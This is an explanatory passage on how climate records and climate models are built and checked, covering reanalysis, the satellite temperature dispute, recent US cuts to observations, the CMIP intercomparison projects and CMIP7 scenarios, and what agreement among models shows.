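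K is the weight given to the observation. It equals f²/(f² + o²), where f is the typical error of the forecast and o is the typical error of the instrument. Say the forecast is 10°C with a typical error of 1°C, and a weather balloon reads 12°C with a typical error of 0.5°C. Then K is 1/1.25, or 0.8, and the corrected value is 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 11.6°C. ERA5 does this for millions of values at once, so a balloon reading also changes the estimates for nearby places and for the wind.

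ECMWF uses one version of the forecasting model throughout, so new software cannot produce an apparent change in climate. New instruments still can, and this is the main weakness of reanalysis. If the model's forecasts are always 1°C too cold at some height, and there are only a few balloons and K is 0.2, the corrected values are 0.8°C too cold. When satellites arrive and K rises to 0.8, the values are only 0.2°C too cold, so the reanalysis shows 0.6°C of warming that never happened. Something similar happened in ERA5, where part of the upper atmosphere came out too cold from 2000 to 2006 and ECMWF had to rerun those years.

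The successor, ERA6, is in production. In *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, Hersbach, Bell and colleagues expect to publish the first part, covering 2007 onwards, towards the end of 2027, and eventually to extend the record back to at least 1950. The boxes will be 14 kilometres wide and the model will include the ocean. Some of the improvement comes from satellite measurements, dating back as far as 1969, that ECMWF and its partners have recovered. ECMWF is producing ERA6 in ten-year pieces and starting each one a year early, which gives slow-changing parts of the system, such as the soil, time to settle and reduces the jumps where the pieces meet.

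### The satellite dispute

Satellites seemed to offer a temperature record that didn't depend on ships or weather stations. Since late 1978, American weather satellites have carried instruments that measure microwaves from oxygen in the air. Warmer oxygen emits more, so researchers can calculate the average temperature of a layer several kilometres deep. In 1990 Roy Spencer and John Christy, who ran the record at the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH), reported almost no warming trend. Their trend stayed near zero for most of the decade while surface thermometers showed warming. In climate models, the lower atmosphere warms faster than the surface, especially in the tropics, so sceptics concluded that either the models or the thermometers were wrong.

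Part of the answer was the satellites' orbits. Thin air slowly drags a satellite downward, which changes the angle at which it views the Earth. Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel showed in 1998 that this had added false cooling to the UAH record. The time of day at which a satellite passes overhead also drifts. One that first passes in the early afternoon may pass in the evening some years later, so ordinary evening cooling looks like a trend. In 2005 Carl Mears and Wentz, of the company Remote Sensing Systems (RSS), found an error in UAH's correction for this drift. The UAH team accepted the finding, and their trend rose. Another group pointed out that some of the microwaves the satellites measure come from the stratosphere, which has cooled as the air below it warmed.

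The UAH and RSS records still differ, although both use the same instruments. *Limits on CO2 Climate Forcing from Recent Temperature Data of Earth* (2008) cites a comparison by Randall and Herman, who traced the gap to how each team joins data from successive satellites and corrects for drift. Compared with weather balloon data, RSS seemed to correct too much. RSS has since revised its record upward. *Impacts and risks of "realistic" global warming projections for the 21st century* (2024) reports that NOAA's satellite record used to be close to RSS's, but a 2023 revision moved it close to UAH's. UAH now shows about 0.15°C of warming a decade and RSS somewhat more than 0.2°C, so the apparent lack of warming has disappeared and the remaining dispute is about the rate.

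The 2024 paper also treats the lower satellite trend as evidence that surface thermometers read too warm, because in climate models the air above warms faster than the surface. This assumes the models have the right ratio of air to surface warming, an odd premise for a paper that rejects their projections. Buoys, Argo floats and infrared satellite instruments also support the recent sea temperatures. The models may be wrong instead. The IPCC concluded in 2021, with medium confidence, that they had overstated warming in the upper tropical atmosphere between 1979 and 2014 by at least 0.1°C a decade, partly because the simulated tropical seas warmed too much.

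### Is it circular to check models against such data?

"Without models, there are no data," the historian Paul Edwards wrote in *A Vast Machine* (2010), answering people who want to wait for real data before they believe a climate simulation. He meant this literally, because nobody can turn scattered readings into a global record without a mathematical model of how instruments behave and how to fill gaps. Reanalysis adds a weather model, and simulations in turn contain observed values. Researchers also keep finding old logbooks and better corrections, so the records are never final. They keep changing slightly while converging on the same warming, which Edwards calls "shimmering."

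Checking a climate model against data that models helped to make would be circular if the processing assumed the result under test. The bucket correction depends on how fast wet canvas loses heat and on what sailors did, so a researcher who thought carbon dioxide had no effect on temperature would have the same reasons to make it. The orbital corrections depend on the measured positions of satellites. RSS comes closer to circularity, because it first took the daily temperature cycle for its drift correction from a climate model. But it relied on the model for the difference between afternoon and evening, not for the response to carbon dioxide.

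Reanalysis is more exposed to circularity. ECMWF's forecasting model calculates radiation and clouds with formulas much like those in climate models, and where observations are few, K is small and the result is mostly forecast. A modeller who checks simulated 1950s clouds over the Southern Ocean against ERA5 is largely comparing one model with another. Europe had many weather stations and balloons in those years, so surface temperature and pressure there are a much fairer test. Whether a check is circular therefore depends on the quantity, the place and the decade.

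Edwards thinks the chance that a grossly different record will emerge is "vanishingly small", because the system behind the records is so large, old and well developed. But a large, old system could still have a shared error. The agreement between land stations, ships and satellites is a stronger reason, since most errors that affect one do not affect the others.

### Cuts in 2025 and 2026

The climate record depends on governments continuing to take measurements, and the United States has begun to take fewer. In March 2025 NOAA reduced weather balloon launches because layoffs had left it short of staff (Pillion, *NOAA Cuts Weather Balloon Launches Due to Staff Shortages After DOGE Layoffs*, 2025). That May it stopped updating its database of billion-dollar weather disasters, though it kept the earlier entries online. In 2026 the Trump administration proposed cutting NOAA's budget by 40%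 (Mother Jones, *Trump cuts to weather data may make forecasts less reliable, experts warn*, 2026). A National Weather Service spokeswoman called claims of missing data misinformation and pointed to the many readings that still arrive each day. In August NOAA ended its support for an annual report on the Arctic climate that had run for 20 years (ABC News, *Federal government ends support for key Arctic climate report*, 2026).

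Losing weather balloons affects more than forecasting, because researchers also use them to check satellites and reanalysis. One missing launch does little harm, but the president-elect of the American Meteorological Society compared the cuts to taking bolts out of a steel building when nobody knows how many can go before it weakens.

In May 2026 the National Science Foundation announced that it would remove most of the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a $386 million network of sensors, moorings and autonomous instruments in the Atlantic and Pacific. The foundation cited changing scientific priorities and new technology. Congress had earlier rejected its request to cut the network's budget by 80% (Kaufman and Roston, *Trump scraps ocean sensors providing crucial data on climate, flooding*). Argo floats still operate, but they drift, whereas the network measured the same places continuously,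 including the sea between Greenland and Iceland, where scientists watch for a weakening of the Atlantic's overturning current. The foundation will keep the network's data centre open and one array off Oregon running through 2028. Researchers will have about ten years of readings from a network designed to run for at least 25.

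## How did modelling groups come to run the same experiments?

By the 1980s several laboratories had global climate models, but when two models disagreed it was hard to tell why. If one group assumed a brighter sun or warmer seas than the other, their results could differ because of those assumptions or because of the models themselves. Outsiders could seldom check which, because each group analysed its own output or shared it only with close collaborators. Climate researchers dealt with both problems through model intercomparison projects (MIPs), in which many groups run the same experiments and publish the output in a common format.

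### From radiation codes to AMIP

Modelling groups began by comparing a single component of their models, the code that calculates how heat radiation passes through air, in an international project that started in 1982. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)* (Durack, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), a history by people who organised many of the later projects, reports that the codes differed by 30 to 70 watts per square metre even for cloudless skies. Doubling carbon dioxide changes the energy budget by only about 4 watts per square metre. The comparison led to a recommendation that modellers check their codes against measurements, and to a field experiment to collect those measurements.

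Later that decade, a project called FANGIO compared 19 versions of atmosphere models. Every group changed the sea surface temperature by the same amount and calculated the resulting change in the heat the simulated planet lost to space. Fixing ΔT in the relation ΔT = F/λ let them find λ without waiting for a simulated ocean to warm. The values of λ differed between models, and the researchers traced most of the difference to clouds.

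The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), which modellers began planning in 1989, extended the idea to a realistic climate. Each group used its atmosphere model to simulate the years 1979 to 1988, with observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice in place of a simulated ocean. All groups were also to assume 345 parts per million of carbon dioxide and sunlight of 1,365 watts per square metre. Differences in simulated rain or wind therefore had to come from the atmosphere models or the simple land surfaces attached to them. If a model produced too little monsoon rain, its developers could rule out a badly simulated ocean as the cause.

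Free computer time helped attract modelling groups. In 1989 the US Department of Energy set up the Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison (PCMDI) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Twelve groups ran their models on the laboratory's machines. Many groups had never run a model for longer than a year. The project eventually included 27 model versions, and 26 teams each analysed one aspect of the results.

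### Coupled models and an open archive

An AMIP run can't predict warming, because the experimenter supplies the sea temperatures. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), begun in 1995, therefore compared models that also simulate the ocean. In its first phase, each group ran its model under constant present-day conditions. The second phase added a run in which carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year. Many early coupled models needed flux adjustments, which are heat and water added artificially at the sea surface to keep the simulated climate from drifting away from the real one. By the third phase, most models no longer needed them.

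The third phase (CMIP3), planned from 2003, let any student download the output, whereas analysts had previously had to register a project with the organisers. Modellers also simulated the period from about 1860 to 1999 for the first time, so anyone could compare the runs directly with the temperature record. By 2009 users had downloaded 470 terabytes from the 39-terabyte archive.

CMIP officially had no fourth phase, because the organisers skipped the number so that CMIP5 would match the IPCC's fifth assessment. The table shows the growth that Durack and colleagues record.

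| Project | Planning began | Experiments | Variables requested | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIP | 1989 | 1 | 32 | about 1 gigabyte |
| CMIP1 | 1995 | 1 | 23 | about 1 gigabyte |
| CMIP2 | 1997 | 2 | 28 | about 500 gigabytes |
| CMIP3 | 2003 | 12 | 143 | 39 terabytes |
| CMIP5 | 2008 | 37 | 986 | 1,500 terabytes |
| CMIP6 | 2013 | 322 | 2,062 | over 16,000 terabytes |

In CMIP5, groups had felt obliged to run every experiment. For CMIP6, the organisers required only a small set of experiments called the DECK (Diagnostic, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima, the German word for climate) and a simulation of the period since 1850. All other experiments belonged to specialist projects on subjects such as clouds, ice sheets or monsoons, and groups could choose which, if any, to join. The organisers approved a specialist project only if at least eight groups committed to its experiments.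 CMIP6 ended up with 22 such projects and 49 modelling groups.

### From input data to archive

Suppose a group wants to contribute near-surface air temperature from its simulation of 1850 to 2021, the historical period in CMIP7, the current phase. It first downloads the forcing data, which describes outside influences such as greenhouse gases, aerosols, volcanic eruptions, sunlight and land use. In CMIP5, groups often chose their own forcing data. For example, the US laboratories GFDL and NASA GISS used different reconstructions of the sun, volcanoes and land use for the same experiment, so differences between their results could come from the inputs rather than the models. Since 2016, the input4MIPs project has collected one recommended set.

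Errors in a shared input reach every model that uses it, so the organisers publish corrections. PCMDI's *input4MIPs source id CMIP7*, a public list of the datasets, carries a warning about a bug in the emissions for 2022 and 2023. The historical run ends in 2021, so groups that had already started it could carry on. A revision of the ozone data caused more work. In February 2026 input4MIPs (2026) advised groups to run their historical simulations with the new version, if possible, before starting simulations of the future. Groups that could not repeat their pre-industrial run could keep the old data for it, since the two versions should be close for that period. The project also asked groups that had run both versions to share their results, which would show how much the change in ozone data matters.

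Next, the group follows the experiment specification, which sets the start and end dates and the starting state. In CMIP7 the historical run must branch from a simulation of the pre-industrial climate that has run for at least 100 years. The simulated ocean may still be settling slowly, and users need those earlier years to measure this drift and subtract it. Organisers also encourage groups to repeat the historical run from several starting points, for instance 20 years apart, so that each run has its El Niños in different years.

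A variable list specifies what each group should save, because no centre can store everything a model calculates, and a variable that only one group saves can't be compared between models. In CMIP6, two or fewer groups supplied 562 of the 2,062 variables requested, and no group supplied 185 of those 562. For CMIP7, 106 authors from 25 countries drew up the request, starting from 132 basic variables.

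The group then rewrites its output in a standard form. Under the Climate and Forecast (CF) conventions, each file includes a description of its contents, such as the units, the grid and the period over which values were averaged. The conventions now define about 4,900 standard names for physical quantities. CMIP adds short labels, such as "tas" for near-surface air temperature, and requires a separate file for each variable. A program called the Climate Model Output Rewriter (CMOR) converts a group's output to follow these rules. An analyst can therefore write one program to calculate, say, Arctic warming and use it on every model's output.

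Finally, the group publishes the files on the Earth System Grid Federation, a worldwide network of data centres that copy one another's data. Each dataset has a version number and an identifier that researchers can cite. Software packages such as ESMValTool compare the files with observations. For CMIP7, the organisers are combining several of these packages into a Rapid Evaluation Framework, which will publish the comparisons next to the data.

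Modelling groups and users have logged more than 460 problems with CMIP6 data, but fewer than a quarter of the groups used the error log. The systems for describing how each model works arrived late in both CMIP5 and CMIP6, so researchers who wanted to know whether two models shared a cloud formula had to piece the answer together from scattered papers. CMIP7 requires a short standard description of every model.

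### What each core run isolates

In the **pre-industrial control**, modellers hold sunlight, greenhouse gases and every other outside influence constant at roughly their 1850 levels. Any year-to-year change is internal variability, and any long trend is drift. They include volcanic haze at its average level for 1850 to 2021. Without it, the simulated ocean would adjust to a world with no eruptions, and the first eruptions of the historical run would then cool the ocean too much.

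The **abrupt quadrupling** experiment raises carbon dioxide to four times the control level in one step and holds it there. The warming is large enough to stand out from internal variability. At first the planet takes in far more energy than it loses, and this imbalance shrinks as the surface warms. Researchers plot the imbalance against the warming and extend the line to zero imbalance to estimate the eventual warming for a quadrupling. Half of that is roughly the equilibrium climate sensitivity. CMIP7 organisers recommend running the experiment for 300 years instead of 150, because the line is not quite straight.

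The experiment in which carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year gives a model's transient climate response. It leaves out aerosols and volcanoes, so it shows how fast the model warms as the heating effect of one gas steadily grows.

Modelling groups still do the AMIP run, which dates from 1989 and tests a model's atmosphere over observed sea temperatures, but it now covers a longer period and uses better data. If a coupled model simulates rainfall badly but its atmosphere does well in this run, the fault probably lies in the simulated ocean or in how the ocean and atmosphere interact.

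The **historical run** includes all the known influences on climate since 1850, and modellers can check it against thermometer records. Because the influences all change at once, this run cannot show which of them caused the warming. To find that out, researchers use extra runs with one influence at a time.

### The design of the seventh phase

*An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) moved the historical run into the DECK and added three short atmosphere-only runs. These keep the sea surface at pre-industrial temperatures while the modeller changes the composition of the air. Because the sea surface cannot warm in response, the change in the planet's energy budget is close to the radiative forcing. Earlier phases encouraged such runs but did not require them. Measuring the forcing separately can reveal differences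 in physics between models that warm by the same amount. With invented numbers, a model with a forcing of 3 and a λ of 1 warms by 3°C, and so does a model with a forcing of 4.5 and a λ of 1.5.

CMIP7 also encourages groups whose models include plants, soils and ocean chemistry to supply carbon dioxide emissions and let the model calculate how much stays in the air. In most earlier experiments, groups specified the concentration for each year. Supplying emissions means that projected warming reflects uncertainty about how well forests and oceans will keep absorbing carbon, but it can also make the simulated concentration wrong. By 2014, CMIP6 models run this way had between 15 parts per million too little carbon dioxide and 20 too much. An excess of 20 on about 400 is 0.07 of a doubling, or about 0.2°C of eventual warming at a sensitivity of 3°C. To separate the two sources of uncertainty,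 CMIP asks these groups to also run one of the future scenarios with specified concentrations.

CMIP6 endorsed entire specialist projects. The Assessment Fast Track replaces this with a limited set of experiments, which the CMIP panel picked from those projects as the most useful for the IPCC's seventh assessment and for people planning for climate change. They include future scenarios, runs with a single cause of warming, runs with half and double the carbon dioxide, and a simulation of the warm period 127,000 years ago. All are optional. The guidance lists 61 experiments, 28 of which are versions of seven scenarios. The specialist projects can still run their other experiments on their own timetables.

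Few CMIP7 results have arrived so far. CMIP expected the first datasets by the summer of 2026 and recommended that groups publish most of the rest by the end of the year, according to Carbon Brief's *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*. On 4 June CMIP (2026) announced that the archive was ready to accept data, but nobody had yet published any. On 1 September Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, wrote that groups were only starting the full simulations and that initial results were due later in the year. Neither CMIP nor Hausfather gave a number of models. Governments have not agreed when the IPCC's reports will appear, so the modellers' deadline may move.

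### Seven scenarios and no forecast

A climate model needs figures for future human emissions as input. Researchers produce these figures with integrated assessment models, which simulate energy use, land use and the economy under assumptions about population, technology and policy. Dunne and colleagues described six scenarios in 2025, and the final set has seven. Hausfather estimated the warming for each with FaIR, a simple climate model that runs much faster than a coupled one. The ranges in the last column run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of FaIR's results.

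| Scenario | Assumption | Net carbon dioxide, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 since 1850–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-low | High until mid-century, net zero by 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-low | Medium until 2040, net zero by 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
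| Low | Warming likely stays below 2°C | 673 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Very low | As little overshoot of 1.5°C as plausible | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |
| Low-to-negative | Higher overshoot, then large removals | 384 | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |

The highest CMIP6 scenario, SSP5-8.5, had total emissions of about 7,600 billion tonnes over the same years, twice as much as the new one. It assumed enormous growth in coal burning, and its emissions reached 126 billion tonnes a year in 2100, compared with 55 billion now. The scenario's designers consider such levels implausible because renewable energy has become cheap, countries have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have grown more slowly. SSP5-8.5 warms by about 1.7°C more than the new medium scenario, and Hausfather attributes about 0.7°C of this gap to real progress. The rest arises because SSP5-8.5 was a worst case that was never very likely,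 although many readers took it for the expected future.

The top warming figure is lower entirely because the new scenarios assume lower emissions at the high end, not because the climate is estimated to be less sensitive. Hausfather ran the old and new scenarios through the same version of FaIR, and warming in the highest scenario fell from about 4.6°C to 3.3°C. Emissions in the lowest scenario rose from about 110 to 310 billion tonnes because the world did not cut emissions after 2020 as the old scenario had assumed.

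Nobody has assigned a probability to any of the seven scenarios, so averaging them would not produce an estimate of anything. The designers say that the medium scenario should not be read as the most likely one, and that the real future could fall outside the whole set. The ranges in the table cover uncertainty about how the climate responds to the assumed emissions, but not uncertainty about the emissions themselves. Hausfather's one-in-four chance that warming passes 4°C by 2150 under the medium scenario applies only if policies stay frozen at their 2025 levels.

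Scenarios also have to differ enough that internal variability doesn't hide the difference between their climates. Dunne and colleagues therefore ask groups to run the highest and lowest scenarios first, so that a centre covers the full range even if it runs out of computer time.

### What the shared runs changed

Groups running a common experiment agreed on most conditions, so researchers could look for the cause of a difference between models in their physics, as FANGIO did with clouds. The inputs changed between phases of CMIP, so one group ran a single model many times with both CMIP5 and CMIP6 forcing data to separate the effect of new inputs from the effect of new models.

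The open archive also let outsiders find mistakes. After users reported errors in CMIP3 data, one modelling centre had to withdraw all its simulations because its model contained a serious bug that its own staff had missed. People who had never built a model began to write the standard evaluations, and most analysis now happens outside the centres that produce the data. This kind of checking works best for faults that make one model stand out from the others or from observations. Agreement among the models does not necessarily mean that they are right, because they can share a fault.

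### The cost to modelling centres

Dunne and colleagues acknowledge that modelling centres bear most of the burden of a CMIP phase, while much of the academic credit goes to people who analyse the output. They also describe how requests from many separate projects piled up in CMIP6 while centres rushed to finish everything in time for the IPCC's sixth assessment. About 16 of the 322 experiments accounted for some 90% of downloads. This supports a shorter list of experiments, although downloads are a crude measure, because an experiment that only a few specialists use can still settle an important point.

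Bjorn Stevens, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg who helped to design CMIP6, criticised CMIP more broadly in 2024. The institute's *Coordinating climate modeling to stimulate climate science* reports his argument that CMIP has become a near-routine service for the IPCC and other users, at an estimated cost of $3 billion, and that it runs on resources meant for research. He thinks this serves society poorly and stifles scientific creativity. He wants a separate organisation to produce regular projections, so that CMIP can drop the IPCC's timetable and return to research questions. Other researchers have argued since the end of CMIP3 for pooling resources in a few very detailed models.

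CMIP's timetable clearly affects what centres do. DKRZ's *CAP7*, a progress report on Germany's contribution to CMIP7, says that the project had used most of its allotted computing power in the year to October 2025 while still tuning its models, and was on course to meet deadlines "imposed by the CMIP7 leadership". Groups have to tune new models with or without CMIP, so the report is stronger evidence that the schedule sets the pace of their work than that it changes which models they build.

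CMIP's organisers reply that participation is voluntary, and that the DECK is mainly runs that groups do anyway when developing a model. Before each phase they ask the centres whether they want another one. This is true, but Durack and colleagues also say that the IPCC's importance is part of why groups take part and that it has set the dates of recent phases. A centre that depends on government money may not feel free to stay out. Dunne and colleagues respond to the proposal for a separate service by saying that no centre, country or international body yet has the models and infrastructure to run one. They designed parts of CMIP7 so that such a service could take them over later.

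Some researchers also dispute that serving policy holds back science. *Bringing it all together* (Jones, Adloff et al., 2024) sets out research priorities intended both to improve understanding of the Earth system and to support international climate policy. *Evolving The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) To Better Support The Climate* (Hewitt and Dunne, 2024) credits CMIP with "massive improvements" in climate models over four decades. But Hewitt and Dunne were writing for the CMIP panel, and faster computers and better satellites also improved the models over that period. Researchers cannot directly test how much of the progress CMIP caused.

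Pielke argues in *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee* that CMIP's governance and transparency have not kept up with its influence, though he alleges no wrongdoing. CMIP's scenarios feed into national climate assessments in the United States, Britain, Japan and many other countries. Since 2022, CMIP has had a full-time office, hosted by the European Space Agency, which documents the CMIP panel's discussions and decisions. Scientists still choose the scenarios, after consulting the people who use them. Funding also remains insecure, because the teams that produce the forcing data, run the models and maintain the archive still depend on national research grants, which can end between one phase and the next.

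## What does it mean when climate models agree?

Modelling groups that run the same experiments often get similar results. When CMIP's sixth phase was nearly complete, the equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) values available for 37 of its models ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C, according to *The latest global climate models present challenges for generating climate projections*, a briefing note by Australia's ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes. How much confidence this agreement deserves depends on where the models came from and whether they could all be wrong for the same reason.

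An ensemble is a set of simulations that researchers analyse together. A pollster who picks 1,000 voters at random from an electoral roll can calculate how far the sample is likely to be from the whole country. CMIP's organisers have no such list of possible climate models to sample from, so they take whatever the centres submit. Researchers call the result an "ensemble of opportunity". Nobody plans the spread of the models' sensitivities, so if a fifth of the models warm by more than 5°C, that does not mean the Earth has a one-in-five chance of doing so.

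### Shared ancestry

Many of the models are also related. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) measured how temperature and rainfall vary across the globe and over time in control simulations, and grouped the models whose patterns were most alike. Models from the same institution were close together, as were models with versions of the same atmosphere component and successive versions of a single model. In a follow-up, Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) proposed shared code as one cause. Another may be that each centre cares about particular aspects of the climate and judges its models against data it chooses.

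Kuma and colleagues (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, sorted 167 models into 12 main families by the history of their code rather than by their output. Some families tend to give warmer or cooler results than others. The models became more dependent on one another in the sixth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, partly because centres submitted more versions of the same model.

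Groups share components because the components work well. *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* (Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla et al., 2026) gives the example of the ocean model NEMO, which both the British and the Norwegian climate models use. One scheme for radiation in cloudy air appears in several American models and in the Canadian, British and Norwegian ones. A flaw in a shared component affects every model that contains it.

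### What thirty models are worth

Suppose that N models each estimate the same quantity, that their errors have variance s², and that the errors of any two models have correlation r. If r is 0, one model's error tells us nothing about another's. If r is 1, all the models make the same error. The variance of the error in their average is:

[N × s² + N(N − 1) × r × s²] / N² = s²(r + (1 − r)/N)

Adding models shrinks the term (1 − r)/N but does not change r. With r = 0.5 and N = 30, the variance is 0.517s², about the same as the 0.5s² that two independent models would give. Another thirty models would reduce it only to 0.508s².

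| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average of 30 models | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.033s² | 30 |
| 0.1 | 0.130s² | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.517s² | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.903s² | 1.1 |

The models' shared error doesn't show up in their spread, because it moves all of them in the same direction. At r = 0.5, the standard deviation among the thirty estimates is about 0.71s. An analyst who assumed independence would divide this by √30 and estimate the uncertainty of the average as 0.13s, but the actual uncertainty is 0.72s. Nobody knows r for ECS, since that would require knowing the true ECS. The same formula applies to any group of imperfect methods, including alignment techniques with a common weakness.

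Shared components affect some projections more than others. The IPCC describes a test on the fifth phase in which researchers counted any two models with the same atmosphere or ocean component as one. This substantially shifted agreement about how El Niño will change, but it moved the average and range of projected global warming over this century by much less than 0.1°C. The test can't detect an error common to every family of models, and nobody had repeated it for the sixth phase when the IPCC wrote its 2021 assessment.

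### Why the average does well against observations

The average of many models usually matches the observed climate better than individual models do, and Katzenberger and colleagues cite many studies that found this. Some of the advantage is guaranteed, because for any quantity:

average of the models' squared errors = squared error of their average + variance among the models

By this measure, the average therefore cannot do worse than the models do on average. For example, if three models put a town's yearly rainfall 20 centimetres too high, 10 too high and 15 too low, their average is only 5 too high, closer than any of them. One model may be the best for this town, but it is unlikely to be the best for every region and variable.

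Averaging cancels only the errors that differ between models. If three models all overestimated rainfall, by 20, 15 and 10 centimetres, their average would be 15 centimetres too high, and the best model would be more accurate. Averaging can also smooth away extremes that only a few models simulate well. Modelling groups tune their models to the recent climate, so a good match to it is weaker evidence that a model will be accurate in a much warmer one. Katzenberger and colleagues cite a 2010 finding that models' skill in simulating the past correlates only weakly with how much change they project.

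### Agreement on a range

Philosophers of science disagree about what agreement between models can establish. Wendy Parker argues that when today's models agree on an open question about the future climate, we cannot infer that scientists should become significantly more confident, because the models leave out some of the same processes and simplify others in the same way. Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, thinks the difficulty lies mainly in which question researchers ask, and contrasts "Is ECS between 1.5 and 4.5°C?" with "Which range is ECS in?"

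He argues that even poor and closely related models can be good evidence on whether ECS is in the range. He imagines ten models, each 1.5 times as likely to give a value inside the range if the true value is there as if it isn't. If the models were independent, their agreement would multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. He divides this by five to allow for a shared error that could also explain the agreement, which leaves about 12. Someone who began at even odds should now be about 92% confident that ECS is in the range.

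Dethier calls the example arbitrary but pessimistic, and the result depends heavily on the penalty of five. If the ten models were copies of one another, the right penalty would be 1.5⁹, or about 38, and together they would provide no more evidence than one model. Real models fall somewhere between copies and fully independent models. Dethier adds that agreement would count against the range only if the models were more likely to agree on a falsehood than on the truth, and that comparisons with observations would probably have exposed such a defect. Parker does not claim the models are this bad. She thinks the value of their evidence is largely unknown, and Dethier replies that this does not oblige anyone to suspend judgement.

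Agreement among models cannot determine which range ECS is in. If every model gives a value between 1.5 and 4.5°C, every model also gives one between 1 and 5°C, so the models agree on both ranges. The way the values cluster favors the narrower range, so Dethier recommends statistical methods that use the whole distribution. But the distribution also depends on which centres submitted models and how many versions they sent, so these methods need to account for that.

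The answer to most open research questions about climate is a range. In 2013 the IPCC judged that equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) was likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C. The models' own range was 2.1 to 4.7°C, but the IPCC weighed several kinds of evidence, not just the models' results. Yes-or-no questions, such as whether people are warming the climate at all, matter more to the public, and scientists consider many of them settled.

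### Tracing disagreement to a cause

Researchers can learn from a disagreement between models if they find out what caused it. In 2010 the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued that researchers generally cannot find the cause, because the parts of a model interact so closely, and modellers patch them so often to make them work together, that nobody can tell which part produced an error.

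In *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, O'Loughlin puts more of the blame on how the comparisons work. In 1979 the climatologist Stephen Schneider proposed a "first law of climate modeling", which says to change no more than one thing at a time when trying to learn what causes what. CMIP models differ in many ways at once, and nobody arranged the differences to be informative. Much of the knowledge of how a model was built and tuned also stays with its team.

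A team working on its own model can follow Schneider's rule. When a model at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) was too warm with new emissions data, its developers ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the problem mainly to its clouds. It's unclear how anyone could trace a difference between two models from separate groups in the same way.

Researchers have still diagnosed errors across models by testing a specific suspected cause. In the first AMIP comparison, some atmosphere models implied that the ocean carried heat northward through much of the Southern Hemisphere, the wrong direction. Gleckler and colleagues suspected the clouds, so they replaced the simulated effect of clouds on radiation with the observed effect. The implied heat flow was then in the right direction. In 2014 Pitari and colleagues compared four models of a proposal to cool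 the Earth by adding sulphur particles to the upper atmosphere. One model gave a different result for polar ozone and temperature because it left out chemical reactions on the particles' surfaces. The researchers knew all four models in detail, which would be much harder with fifty.

O'Loughlin suggests that modellers keep a shared list of past errors, with their symptoms and causes, and write down which errors they expect before looking at new results. He would begin with three or four models, though he admits that so few would miss many kinds of error.

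### The hot models

For years, analysts usually weighted every model equally, a practice known as "model democracy". This did little harm in the fifth phase of CMIP because the models' sensitivities happened to cover about the same range as the IPCC's assessment of all the evidence. In the sixth phase, many models fell outside the IPCC's likely range. Its 2021 assessment put ECS very likely between 2 and 5°C and likely between 2.5 and 4°C. Of the 50 models counted in Gavin Schmidt's *#NotAllModels* (2021), 40 were in the very likely range, only 23 were in the likely range, and eight were above 5°C. According to Carbon Brief's *Guest post: How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), 27% of the new models were more sensitive than any model in the fifth phase.

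Schmidt notes that most of the eight hot models came from highly respected groups and did very well at simulating today's climate. Correcting the Southern Ocean clouds had raised the sensitivity of some. But several studies found that the most sensitive models reproduced past warming poorly, and those tested on the last ice age had trouble simulating it. Three of the eight came from Britain's Hadley Centre and two from NCAR, so they counted as fewer than eight independent results. Kuma and colleagues found that weighting models by family or shared code narrowed the gap between the fifth- and sixth-phase averages.

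The IPCC did not use the new models' sensitivities directly as evidence for ECS. For global temperature, it took three studies that had adjusted the models' projections to fit observed warming, and combined them with an emulator, a very simple model that reproduces the global temperature of more complex ones. The emulator gets its two main settings from the assessed ECS and transient climate response (TCR):

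λ = F/ECS and κ = F/TCR − F/ECS

As in ΔT = F/λ, F is the forcing and λ is the heat loss per degree of warming, while κ is the heat the ocean takes up per degree. With F = 4, an ECS of 3°C and a TCR of 1.8°C, λ is 1.33 and κ is 0.89. These settings come from the assessment, so they don't depend on how many hot models the centres submitted.

The resulting projections for 2100 were 0.2 to 0.7°C cooler than the plain average of the models, depending on the scenario. For many other quantities the IPCC still gave the models equal weight, because it knew of "no universal, robust method" for weighting them. To allow for errors the models might share, it gave the range that covers 90% of the models only about a two-thirds chance of containing the true value.

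The IPCC had released its adjusted projections only for global temperature and sea level, so researchers studying local heatwaves, crops or floods still had to use the raw models, and many simply averaged them. In *Climate simulations* (*Nature*, 2022), Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues urged them to follow the IPCC in weighting models by how well they reproduce other evidence. Climate Foresight's *The "hot model" problem* gives the example of a study that projected 18°C of warming by 2300 and a mass extinction in the oceans under high emissions.

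The guest post, by the same researchers, offers two remedies. Users can keep only the models whose TCR is between 1.4 and 2.2°C, the IPCC's likely range. This closely reproduces the assessed warming and discards 40% of the models, whereas a similar filter based on ECS would discard 60%. Alternatively, users can compare all the models at the same amount of warming, say 2°C, in whichever year each one reaches it. They then need a separate estimate of when the real world will reach that level.

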